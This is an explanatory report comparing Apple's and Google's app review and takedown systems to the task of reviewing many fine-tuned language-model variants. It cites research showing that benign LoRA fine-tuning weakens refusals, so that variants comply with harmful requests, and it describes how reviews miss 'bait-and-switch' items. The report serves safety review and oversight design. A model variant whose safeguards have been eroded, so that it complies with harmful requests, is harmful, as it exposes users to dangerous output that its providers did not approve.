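# App Store Review and Content Moderation as Models for Reviewing AI Model Variants

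## Model variants and the three stages of large-scale review

A large language model generates text by passing its input through billions of learned numbers called weights. A company that has trained such a model can cheaply adapt it into many versions, such as one for a bank's help desk, one for a video game or even one for each customer. Each version may behave differently from the original, and no staff could examine a million of them by hand before release. App stores and social networks have worked at that scale for years. Apple and Google decide which programs people can install from their stores, and Meta decides which posts stay up. All three use some mixture of software checks, human reviewers and removal after publication. Their experience is the closest existing guide to how a provider might review AI model variants, although a set of weights is less familiar to inspect than an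 app or a post.

### Weights, base models and adapters

Most of a model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step of the computation, the model multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W and passes the result to the next step. Training sets the entries of W. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's behaviour and produces a model variant. The model that the variants share as a starting point is called the base model.

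Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, so each variant takes up as much space as the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving W alone. It trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W, and the variant then computes

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x.

The adapter consists of a pair of matrices, B and A, for each matrix W that the developer chooses to adapt. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, each holds 65,536 numbers, and together they add 131,072, or 1/128 of the original. The inner dimension, here 16, is the adapter's rank. This rank is realistic. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 adapters on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found a median rank of 16. The median adapter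 file for a base model with 8 billion weights was 160 MiB, compared with roughly 16 GB for the model itself at two bytes per weight.

A provider can run an adapter in two ways. It can add BA to W in advance, which adds no computation per word of output but requires a full copy of the model for each variant. Or it can keep one copy of W in memory and compute BAx separately. The server can then process requests for different variants together on the same base model. These requests share the multiplication by W, but the server must compute each adapter's contribution separately, a complication that *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes. In the example above, computing BAx separately adds less than one percent to the work on that matrix.

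Only the adapters in use need to be in fast memory, so the catalogue can be very large. When a request specifies an adapter that the server does not already hold, the server loads it from storage. Mind Lab (2026), in *MinT*, built a catalogue of one million adapters over a shared base model and audited 256 of them. This was a demonstration of capacity, not a service with a million customers. Kliukovkin notes that the serving tests kept only 64 of the adapters ready for use, and that the median is 20 adapters among 47 research systems that state the size of their main experiment.

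In the same survey, Kliukovkin examined 62 serving systems and found that none addresses the admission of untrusted adapters, meaning the decision whether a given adapter should run at all. Three further papers, which the survey could not code, appear to touch parts of the problem. Engineers have worked much more on loading variants quickly than on what should happen before they load.

### How far personal variants have got

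Adapters are in commercial use. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company that runs hundreds of them across products with millions of customers, and adds that large cloud providers store and serve their customers' adapters. But in these cases an adapter typically belongs to a product or business, and many people use it.

Researchers have built personal variants, each trained on one user's data and served only to that user. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compare several designs, including one that trains a private adapter of 4.19 million numbers for each user. They argue that this design scales poorly and that much of what the adapters learn is redundant. They found that 32 directions learned from other users' adapters captured between 54% and 68% of the size of a new user's update,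 depending on the task. Their alternative keeps nearly everything in a shared pool and trains eight numbers per user. If that design became standard, the privately trained part of a variant would be tiny, and most of what a reviewer had to examine would be common to all users.

There is less evidence of sales. The best-known assistants personalise by memory. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT stores details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code saves notes on their preferences. Such notes can shape the answers while all users share the same weights. The start-up Engram trains knowledge into weights, but *Memory and Continual Learning*, a page by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes that knowledge as a team's. Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the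 legal AI firm Harvey (Quartz, 2026). Its work on Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

Two vendors advertise something closer to the personal variant. Fireworks AI offers to serve hundreds of personalised adapters at the price of one base model, and Personal AI promises "One Person, One AI" in *Welcome to MODEL-1*. Neither pitch shows how many people have their own weights. Outsiders have little evidence for checking such claims, since Kliukovkin found no public log of language-model requests that records which adapter served which request. As of late 2026, it seems that serving adapters per user is technically feasible and on offer, but that there is no public evidence of a mass-market assistant that works this way.

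### Why a variant needs review

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. Further training can partly undo this, even when nothing in the new data concerns crime or danger. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) described the effect as consistent across open models such as Llama-2 and closed ones such as ChatGPT.

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 variants of eight chat models, 120 of them with LoRA, by fine-tuning on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and one each of programming tasks, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions. Training was short, with 1,600 examples in each LoRA run. They then gave each variant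 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether the answers complied. The compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 variants (61%).

Some of the increases were far larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training and with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the instruction or programming data. In one variant of Ministral-8B, compliance rose from 24.3% to 91.7%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA variants of the seven main models, while the mathematics and medical sets mostly left refusals unchanged. However, GSM8K raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points.

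The results count against approving a dataset and skipping review of the variants trained on it. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run three times, changing only the random seed, and the three variants differed in compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 pairings of model and dataset, some runs crossed the ten-point line and others did not. Laboratories also disagree about particular datasets. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on GSM8K, while Cao and colleagues saw refusals hold with the same model and dataset, presumably because the training settings or the tests differ.

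Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the variants. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 variants. At the last position before the answer begins, however, harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side. The more a variant's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (a rank correlation of −0.87). So the weakened variants still represent the distinction but act on it less. A provider that holds both the base model and the variant could perhaps use that drift as a warning sign, though Cao and colleagues were trying to explain the loss of refusals and did not test a screening tool.

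The 61% figure shows that good intentions and clean-looking data do not make a variant safe to release without review. It does not estimate how often personal variants would go wrong, because none of the five datasets was a single person's history.

### Three stages of review

Large platforms divide review into three stages, in differing proportions. The first is automated triage. Software compares each item with known violations or gives it a risk score, then passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person. For a model variant, triage might mean running a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. Such checks are inexpensive and can run continuously, but they catch roughly what their makers anticipated. A variant can refuse every request in the test set and still comply when the same request is reworded. Triage can also wrongly block a variant, such as one used by a nurse, because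 its answers mention lethal doses. Changing the threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

Human review can cover every item or only those that triage forwards. People understand context better than filters do, but they work under time limits, interpret the same rule differently and see only the part of an item they happen to open. Seeing only part of the item is a bigger problem with a chat model, because its behaviour is spread over all the conversations it could have. Reviewers who see only forwarded items also cannot correct violations that triage missed.

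The remaining stage is takedown, in which the platform removes an item after release because of a complaint, a new scan or a news story. Takedown can catch problems nobody could have foreseen, because it draws on real use. But the harm may already have happened by then, and an item that draws no complaints may be harmless, or its harm may have gone unnoticed. Complaints can also be mistaken or malicious, which can lead the platform to remove something acceptable.

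### Counting the errors

The same two mistakes can occur at every stage. A wrongful removal (false positive) blocks or removes an acceptable item, while a miss (false negative) lets a violating item through. The invented figures below show 1,000 items after review.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or removed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Let through | 10 | 930 | 940 |
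| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked items that broke the rules, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of all violating items the system caught, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all items that involve a violation, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Some platforms count prevalence by views, so a violating post with a million readers weighs more than one with ten. Some count only the violations that remain after review, which in this table are the 10 misses among the 940 items let through. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

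Precision falls sharply when violations are rare, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 items broke the rules, and the system still caught 80% of violations and blocked about 2% of acceptable items. It would catch 4 violations and wrongly block about 21 acceptable items, so precision would fall from 67% to 16%.

In the table, the system blocked 60 of 1,000 items, a rejection rate of 6%. It made 20 wrongful removals and missed 10 violations, an error rate of 3%. The rejection rate does not determine the error rate. With the same 60 rejections and 50 violating items, the system could make as few as 10 errors, by blocking all 50 violating items and 10 acceptable ones, or as many as 110, by blocking 60 acceptable items and missing every violation. An outsider usually does not know how many items are violating, and so cannot calculate even this range.

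Measuring the error rate requires a second review. Re-examining a random sample of the blocked items more carefully gives an estimate of precision. Appeals are a poorer substitute, since many people whose items were wrongly blocked never appeal. Recall is harder to estimate because the misses are among the items let through. In the table, a random sample of 94 of those 940 items would contain one miss on average, and quite possibly none. A store that announces only how many submissions it rejected is publishing the 60 but not the split into 40 and 20.

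## How Apple reviews every app before release

Apple uses all three stages of review, but it does most of the work before release. Software and then a person check every app and update before it reaches users through the App Store. Apple's volumes, staffing and mistakes therefore give some idea of what it would involve for a provider to have a person look at each of its model variants.

*App Store* (2025), a risk assessment that Apple filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act, gives the fullest description of the procedure. Apple blacked out some of the tests in the public version, presumably to avoid helping people get around them. More detail came out in 2021, when Epic Games took Apple to trial over its control of the store.

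### From upload to approval

Before reviewing an app, Apple requires the developer to prove their identity and compares their details with sanctions lists and with accounts it has already closed. It rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The developer then uploads the app with its name, description and other listing details, and Apple can reject it for having placeholder text in the listing.

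Apple then runs automated checks. In static analysis, software examines the app's files without running them. It searches, for example, for web addresses that Apple has already linked to harmful content, or for code that could change what the app does after approval. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store*, a news report from the Epic trial, says the software also checks the app's size, keywords and entitlements (the protected phone functions it asks to use). In dynamic analysis, the software installs the app on a device, launches it and explores it, monitoring behavior such as battery use, file access and requests for the camera or microphone.

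The software also compares each new submission with a collection of malicious apps, developers, suspicious keywords and web addresses that Apple has built up over more than a decade. Apple now uses AI to measure how similar apps are and to identify worrying changes in updates. These comparisons should help most against spam and copies. In 2025, Apple rejected more than 371,000 submissions for being spam, copies or otherwise misleading.

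A human reviewer then receives the app along with the warnings from the software. The reviewer tries out its features and judges it by Apple's guidelines, which have five main parts: safety, performance, business, design and legal. Much of this judgment depends on context. Apple explains that a reviewer would probably object to a calculator that wanted access to the user's photos, though the same request is normal in many other apps. Apple has more than 500 reviewers, who together cover 81 languages. They train for four to six weeks before they start. They pass difficult cases to specialists or lawyers, and the hardest go to a board of senior managers.

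Reviewers cannot see everything that will later appear in an app, and Apple says it cannot monitor what people post inside another company's app. It requires apps that let people post to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and contact details for the developer. Reviewers check whether these look sufficient.

When Apple rejects a submission, the developer can correct the fault and resubmit, or appeal to the App Review Board, a group of experienced Apple reviewers. In 2025 the company reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These are submissions rather than apps, so an app that fails twice and then passes counts three times. Most rejections were not about safety in the narrow sense. Around 65% cited the performance rules, which cover bugs, crashes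 and inaccurate listings, and only 7% cited the safety rules. (One submission can break several rules.)

Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. Presumably many of these developers had fixed a genuine fault, while others had done nothing wrong and persuaded Apple of it. Apple does not separate the two groups, so outsiders cannot use the figure to count wrongful rejections.

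### Removal and appeal

Apple keeps scanning apps after approving them, partly because some of them change. Its software also searches user reviews for complaints. People make the final decision to remove an app, at least in the EU, where Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) says the company removes no app based on automated tools alone.

Apple admits that the first review cannot succeed every time. A fraudulent developer may submit what looks like a simple game and turn it into something else after approval. Apple blocked or removed 17,000 of these "bait-and-switch" apps in 2024 and removed nearly 59,000 in 2025. It is unclear from these totals whether the trick became more common or Apple got better at spotting it. All of the apps removed in 2025 had passed both the software and a human reviewer. If a hidden switch counts as a violation at the time of review, the review missed at least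 that many violations.

Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025 from a store that holds about 2.2 million. Nearly all were removed for fraud (90,608) or in a clean-up of outdated apps (72,271). Government demands led to 2,045 takedowns, more than half of them in Russia, and each applies only in the country that demanded it.

Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple decides the appeals itself, and its board may well repeat whatever misreading led to the removal, so the figure doesn't show that the remaining appealed removals were correct. Apple says the number is low because most of the appealed removals involved fraud or illegality. That explanation assumes the findings of fraud were correct, which an accuracy figure would need to test.

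The appeals are also far from a random sample. They amount to about 16% of the year's removals, and a professional fraudster has little to lose by appealing every time, which would lower the restoration rate. The appeals concern only apps that were once in the store, so they provide no evidence about the 2.09 million rejections before release or about bad apps that are still available.

In the first half of 2025, Apple received 1,337 complaints in the EU through several channels, which cover decisions about apps, advertisements and user reviews. By 1 July it had decided 1,003 of them and reversed itself in 179 cases, or 18%. That is eleven times the restoration rate for removed apps, so the result depends heavily on which complaints are counted. Neither figure is an error rate. Apple probably has something close to one, because it audits its reviewers' work, but it includes none in these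 reports.

### The errors that came out in court

*Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), the decision in Epic's case against Apple, contains the closest thing to a public error rate for App Review. Philip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, testified that the rate was around 15% in 2015. The court considered this relatively small, and an Apple executive serving at the time of the trial agreed that there were generally few errors.

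A 15% error rate would mean about 15,000 mistakes a week, since Apple's trial documents, as MacRumors reported, described 500 reviewers handling about 100,000 submissions a week. However, the 15% figure is nearly useless as a guide to Apple's accuracy in 2026, because the court did not explain whether it counted bad apps that passed, good apps that failed, or both, nor how anyone had identified the errors. The court also noted that some of the weaknesses in evidence seemed to date from before Apple introduced dynamic analysis.

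Both companies quoted rejection rates at the trial, and the district court rightly gave them no weight as evidence of accuracy. Changes in the rate aren't evidence of accuracy either. Apple rejected 33% to 35% of submissions between 2017 and 2019, close to 40% in 2020, almost 25% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. The fall since 2020 could mean either that developers have learned the rules or that reviewers have become more lenient.

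Individual failures were easier to find. After an app about school shootings got into the store, Trystan Kosmynka, the Apple director who answered questions about review, wrote in an email that he was "dumbfounded" that his team had missed it. In August 2020, Epic submitted an update to its game Fortnite that contained an undisclosed option to pay Epic directly and so avoid Apple's commission. The option was inactive while Apple reviewed and approved the update. Epic activated the option from its own servers ten days after introducing it, and Apple removed the game the same day. The court called apps that change after review "Jekyll and Hyde" apps and found that Apple had limited ability to prevent them.

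### What a reviewer adds to the operating system

Epic argued that the operating system already provides most of the protection iPhones need, whatever shop an app comes from. The district court listed three such protections. Apple scans for known malware. It requires developers to sign their code with a certificate, so that it can trace a harmful app to its maker. It also confines each app to a "sandbox", which stops the app from doing anything the user has not authorised. Mickens, Epic's security expert, regarded review as a secondary check on top of these.

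The court found this argument flawed because users can authorise things by mistake. For example, a malicious program might pose as a dating app and ask for access to photos. If the user agrees, the program encrypts the photos and demands a ransom. The sandbox allows this because the user gave permission. A human reviewer can notice that an app does not match its description, or that a game of noughts and crosses has no reason to use the camera. The court thought these tasks straightforward but held that a computer could not do them. That finding was about the software of 2021 and would need retesting before anyone relied on it now.

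Review also deals with apps that do nothing technically forbidden, such as scams, pirated copies and offensive material. Nudity may be acceptable in a medical app but not in a game. Mickens agreed that the operating system does not protect users against such content. Apple's expert, Rubin, added that automated tools search for signs of past threats and so do worse against new ones. Kosmynka testified that his reviewers had found new kinds of abuse that the tools had missed.

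It is less clear how much all this reduces harm. Epic pointed to bad apps in the store, and the court replied that such anecdotes do not show how many there would be without review. That is fair, but Apple had no such comparison either. The court did cite a Nokia report that attributed higher malware rates on Android phones to apps from outside Google's store, but it acknowledged elsewhere that Android differs from Apple's system in other ways that could affect the rates, including a weaker sandbox. The case for human review therefore rests mainly on people's ability to recognise certain kinds of deception, and much less on any measurement of how often reviewers do so.

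### A million removed apps

Independent evidence about the store is rare because Apple does not let outsiders inspect its decisions. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021) instead studied the results of those decisions, comparing daily snapshots of the entire store from January 2019 to April 2020 using data from an app analytics company. It counted an app as removed if the app appeared one day and was missing the next.

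In total, 1,033,488 apps were removed. Removals averaged 2,324 a day but surged roughly every four weeks, with 33,173 on one day, which suggests regular clean-ups. Most of the apps had hardly any users. About 95% had never reached the top 1,500 in their category, 85% had no ratings, and two-thirds had gone at least a year without an update.

Half of the removed apps had been in the store for more than 1,000 days, but Lin goes too far in treating this as a sign that harmful apps survive for a long time in the dataset as a whole. The snapshots don't show whether Apple removed an app or its developer withdrew it, and an old, unmaintained app may have complied with every rule when Apple approved it. About 35% of the apps later came back, more than half of those within ten days. Some of these developers had probably fixed a problem quickly, but others may have taken their own apps down for a while.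 Apple's count of removals in 2025 is far below Lin's total, which also points to many voluntary withdrawals, unless Apple's clean-ups were much larger in 2019.

Lin selected 854 popular apps that had ranked in the top ten of their category shortly before they disappeared from the App Store. Two researchers separately read each app's user reviews, description and search keywords, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one or more likely reasons for 722 of the removals.

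| Likely reason for removal | Apps | Share of the 722 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated rankings, for example with fake reviews | 488 | 68% |
| Description did not match the app | 405 | 56% |
| Illegal content | 400 | 55% |
| Tricking users into purchases | 119 | 16% |
| Poor quality, such as crashes | 105 | 15% |

Many of the apps that disappeared were gambling apps in disguise. Fawn weather pass, which posed as a weather forecast, had 119,759 ratings by the time it disappeared. The researchers, not Apple, inferred the reasons for the disappearances, and some of the ratings may have been fake. Still, this is good evidence that apps with serious faults passed review and then climbed to the top of the charts.

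Lin also trained classifiers to tell the removed popular apps from 759 ordinary popular ones, using only public information. The best overall model had a recall of 82% and a precision of 86%. Its most useful predictor was the number of users who had posted duplicate reviews. The warning signs were usually visible before an app was removed. When Lin withheld the last six days of data before each removal, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.83 to 0.79.

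These results would look worse in practice, because about half the apps in the test were bad. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged roughly one in seven of the ordinary apps. If 10 in every 1,000 popular apps deserved removal, it would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 140 others. That could help Apple choose which apps a person should review again, but it is far too inaccurate for removing apps automatically. The model also relies on public signals, such as reviews from many users and search rankings, that a personal variant with a single user would not generate.

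### The surge of 2026

AI coding tools have since made apps much easier to produce. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) recounts April 2026 news reports of an 84% year-on-year jump in submissions. By October, Apple had told the site that it processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, more than double the 2025 average.

The table shows what this means for a staff of 500. The last column assumes that each reviewer spends an entire 40-hour week reviewing apps.

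| Period | Submissions per week | Submissions per reviewer | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 100,000 | 200 | 12 |
| 2024 | 149,000 | 299 | 8 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 350 | 7 |
| 12 weeks to October 2026 | 378,000 | 756 | 3 |

The staffing figure in the 2026 row is a guess, because the count of "over 500" reviewers dates from August 2025 and Apple may have hired more since. Reviewers would also have more time for difficult apps if minor updates take only a moment, or if software rejects some submissions before a person sees them. Even so, Apple would need about 1,890 reviewers to spend 12 minutes on every submission at the 2026 volume.

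In May, Apple wrote that its review process had "seamlessly scaled" to handle the surge. But in October, several small and mid-sized game studios anonymously told Mobilegamer.biz that they faced waits of several weeks. One had five apps that had been waiting for more than a week, all of which Google had approved within 24 hours. Another complained of rejections that seemed automated and were based on wrong conclusions, and of Apple flagging games as copies because they shared common mechanics or a visual style. An overly sensitive similarity check would produce mistakes like these, though the studio could only guess at the cause.

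Apple said that reviews took 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates, and that some new apps needed longer. These figures are compatible with the studios' complaints. If 95% of submissions took one day and the other 5% took 11 days, the average would be 1.5 days, but almost 19,000 submissions a week would take 11 days. An average per submission also leaves out the total delay for an app that is reviewed three times. However, studios with a grievance are the most likely to contact a journalist, and one studio that had updated an established game had noticed no change.

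That studio's experience fits Apple's response to the backlog. Apple gave priority to updates of existing apps, automated more of the work, improved its detection of abuse and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing it. These are sensible ways to save reviewers' time, but prioritizing updates works only because so many submissions are for apps Apple has already reviewed. If a model provider acquired a million customers and trained a variant for each, all the variants would be new.

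It is too early to know whether the rush has let more bad apps through. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats*, published before the October complaints, noted that fraudulent or deceptive apps still occasionally get past Apple, but named none. Apple has not yet published its removal figures for 2026, which will again count only the apps it catches.

### Who benefits from the review

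Apple can afford more reviewers. Its standard commission on digital sales is 30%, or 15% for developers who earn less than $1 million a year. The district court found that Apple had chosen the 30% rate without considering what the store cost to run. An accountant for Epic estimated that the store's operating margin was above 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple disputed the method, but the court accepted it, partly because Apple's internal calculations gave similar results. The court also found that Apple had been slow to hire reviewers or adopt automated tools, and that it invested little in the store's core functions.

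Apple has a commercial reason to keep bad apps out. A scam in the store can become a news story, and in Apple's own surveys, between 50% and 62% of users in most countries said that security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone. Apple has less reason to avoid rejecting good apps, because the developer bears the loss and users never find out what they missed. These incentives would tend to make reviewers cautious in doubtful cases, although pressure to clear the queue has the opposite effect.

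Developers pay Apple a commission and also face delays and repeated submissions. The court recognised these burdens but also saw a benefit. People trust the store enough to download apps from companies they have never heard of, which matters most to small and new developers.

A more serious worry is that Apple reviews its competitors' apps. Its reviewers enforce commercial rules as well as safety rules. At the time of the trial, one commercial rule barred apps from directing customers to other ways of paying. Shoemaker said that Apple had used review "as a weapon against competitors" and had rejected the Google Voice app on a pretext. The court was unconvinced because it found little objective evidence beyond his testimony, and he had acknowledged that Google Voice was the first app of its kind and that Apple had not known how to respond.

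Apple's written rules did more visible damage to rivals than any biased reviewer did. Apple rejected game-streaming services from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, each of which would have offered many games through one app. It then changed its guidelines to allow streaming, but only if each game had its own app and was reviewed individually. None of the three companies had accepted those terms by the time of the trial. Even reviewers who applied this rule perfectly would have kept the services out.

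Apple argued at the trial that mistakes are a reason to improve review, not abolish it. Without review, Kosmynka said, the iPhone would be a "free for all" and dangerous for children. This is a good reason to keep review despite a few bad apps, but it does not explain why Apple must also be the only seller. The district court accepted that review protected users. On the evidence before it, the court did not find Apple to be an illegal monopolist, though it struck down the rule against directing customers to other ways of paying. But it was persuaded that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Apple objected that thorough review might not scale under this arrangement. The court answered that Apple already reviewed every app in its store, so scaling depended on how much it was willing to spend.

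In the EU, Apple has had to let iPhone owners install apps from other stores. Those apps skip the standard App Store review but must pass a check Apple calls notarization. MacRumors' *Apple Does Deep Dive Into Security Protections and Risks* (2024) describes it as an automated scan plus a human check for malware, serious fraud and apps that do not work as advertised. Apple kept this requirement when it rewrote its European terms in August 2026, according to *Apple Overhauls App Store Terms for the EU* by the law firm REVERA. Under the new terms, Apple takes 5% of digital transactions in apps from outside its store, according to a company statement in *Archive for August 18, 2026* (2026).

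## How Google Play and the Chrome Web Store check items after release

Apple has a person look at every submission. Google leaves more decisions to software and relies more on checks after release, both in Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, and in the Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions for the Chrome browser. Google can also disable harmful apps already installed on phones. Outside researchers have tracked both stores, so there is some evidence of how long bad items stay available.

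### From developer account to published app

In 2023, Google began asking developers for more identity details and told those with new personal accounts to test their apps before releasing them. Its developer tools also run pre-review checks for common reasons for rejection, such as a broken privacy policy link, so developers can fix these problems before submitting.

Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app. According to its *Enforcement Process*, automated models remove some violations on their own and send cases that depend on context to trained reviewers, whose decisions become training data for the models. In 2025 Google added generative AI to help reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster, though its announcement gives no measure of the improvement.

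This arrangement saves a lot of staff time, but if reviewers mostly see what the models flag, the new training data will contain few examples of what the models miss. User reports and investigations Google starts itself should fill some of that gap.

Google keeps rechecking apps after publication. If it rejects an update, the previous version stays available. If it removes an app, every version disappears from the store. A suspension also counts as a strike against the developer, and several strikes can close the account and any related accounts.

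### Reaching apps that people have already installed

Removing an app from the store stops new downloads but leaves existing copies on people's phones. Google handles those copies with Play Protect, a scanner built into Android phones that use Google's services. It checks every app on the phone once a day, including those from outside the store, and contacts Google's servers when an app looks suspicious.

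Play Protect's response depends on how dangerous the app seems. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it automatically removes the most harmful apps. It disables less harmful ones, which stay on the phone with their data recoverable, and the user can turn them back on. In other cases it warns the user and leaves them to uninstall the app. Users can switch Play Protect off, according to Google's help page. Developers can appeal if it wrongly flags their app.

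The power to remove an app matters because people are slow to act on warnings. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) covered 11.7 million devices running a NortonLifeLock security product that could warn users about a harmful app but not delete it. Such apps stayed on a device for about 20 days on average. That figure is probably too high for harmful apps in general, because the study counted only apps detected at least twice on the same device. Users acted much faster when the harm was obvious. Apps from one family that displayed fake FBI warnings lasted half an hour on average.

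### Why Google blocked fewer apps in 2025

In February 2026, Google (2026) reported that it had blocked far fewer apps than in the year before. The table also includes the figures from Google's earlier summaries.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |

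Google says its defenses are discouraging bad actors from trying. That is possible, but the same figures could also mean that Google missed more violating apps. Suppose, for illustration, that developers submitted 2.5 million violating apps in 2024. Google would then have caught 94% of them. The 1.75 million apps it blocked in 2025 could mean that developers submitted 2.5 million again and Google caught only 70%, letting 750,000 through, or that Google still caught 94% and developers submitted only about 1.85 million.

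The count can also fall even if no criminals give up, because pre-review checks let honest developers correct mistakes that Google would previously have rejected. Since its 2023 report, Google has calculated violations from the messages it sends to developers, so a change in when it sends them could also alter the total.

Removals after release fell in 2025, which gives Google's reading some support. If many more bad apps had passed review, later checks should have found some of them, and removals should have risen. Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026), which draws on Google Play's annual transparency report, puts removals in 2025 at just over 2 million, nearly half the number in 2024. But this is weak evidence, since a store that has become worse at spotting violations could miss them both before and after release, and a large clean-up in 2024 would also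 make the 2025 figure look low.

Play Protect also found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, up from 13 million. Bad actors may have moved outside Google Play, as the deterrence theory would predict. However, the number of apps that Play Protect scanned each day rose from 200 billion to 350 billion, so the increase may also reflect more scanning.

A rate of harmful installs would be more useful than any of these totals, and Google publishes something close to one. Google's *Android ecosystem security* charts the percentage of devices with at least one potentially harmful app from Google Play over a rolling 12 months. SecurityWeek reported that, among devices that used only Google Play, 0.09% had a harmful app in 2017 and 0.08% in the first three quarters of 2018. For devices that also installed apps from elsewhere, the figures were about 0.82% and 0.68%.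 A rate of 0.08% is low, but it still amounts to 800,000 devices for every billion in use.

The question about 2025 remains open because a public copy of Google's data, *Android Ecosystem Security*, covers only 2017 to 2024. A newer figure would help, especially if the rate had stayed flat while the number of blocked apps fell. But it would still include only the harmful apps that Google had recognised, so the best test would be a careful second review of a random sample of published apps.

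Deterrence and better preparation by honest developers probably both contributed to the fall, but Google has not published enough to show how much each did, or to rule out that it missed more bad apps. Google also has an interest in the flattering explanation. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* observes that the company has long justified its fees by pointing to its spending on safety.

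### What outsiders found in the store

Google missed some basic violations in 2025. It bars loan apps from requesting eight permissions, including access to contacts and photos, because some lenders have used such data to harass borrowers and their families. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) examined 342 loan apps that regulators in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines had approved. They found that 147 of the apps (43%) broke Google's policy.

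A program can read an app's requested permissions directly from its files, so this should be one of the easier rules to enforce automatically. Requesting a permission does not prove misuse, but the researchers also ran apps and found 37 that sent sensitive data as soon as they opened, before the user had registered. After the researchers reported the flagged apps, Google removed 93 of them, which together had more than 300 million installs. This is good evidence of a gap in one category where abuse was already well known, but it does not give a miss rate for the whole store or show whether 2025 was worse than 2024.

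More cases emerged in October 2026. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 1,900 apps on over 500,000 devices. McAfee sells protection against such apps, so it has a reason to publicise them. The same month, Google removed an app that impersonated Chrome and had more than 100,000 downloads, according to *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

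Public complaints are one way to find such apps, but not all apps receive them. Collins (2026) warned in *Watch out, Google Play's Early Access could become a breeding ground* that apps in Google Play's Early Access program have no public reviews or ratings. These apps therefore lack the kind of signal that Lin found most useful for predicting removals from Apple's store.

### How long harmful apps stay available

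Shen and colleagues also used their data to estimate how long harmful apps stayed in Google Play. An app must have been available whenever a phone installed it from the store, so the time between its first and last recorded installs gives a minimum for how long it was there. Between January 2019 and February 2020, the average was 77.6 days.

The averages for Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Oppo's stores were around 30 days, but this doesn't necessarily mean that those companies acted faster. A store with fewer installs in the sample will tend to show a shorter gap between the first and last install, even if its apps stay up just as long. The researchers also followed each version of an app separately, so a frequently updated app could have been available for much longer than any one of its versions.

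They inferred that Google had removed 91% of the harmful versions by the end of the study, because no phone installed them again. Some may instead have stopped attracting new users, and developers may have withdrawn others, as with the missing apps in Lin's study of Apple's store. An app's disappearance is also weak evidence that it broke the rules. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) followed apps that its classifier suspected of having the wrong age rating. After nine months, 34.5% of them had gone from Google Play, compared with 29.1% of the apps that seemed to be rated correctly.

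### The Chrome Web Store study

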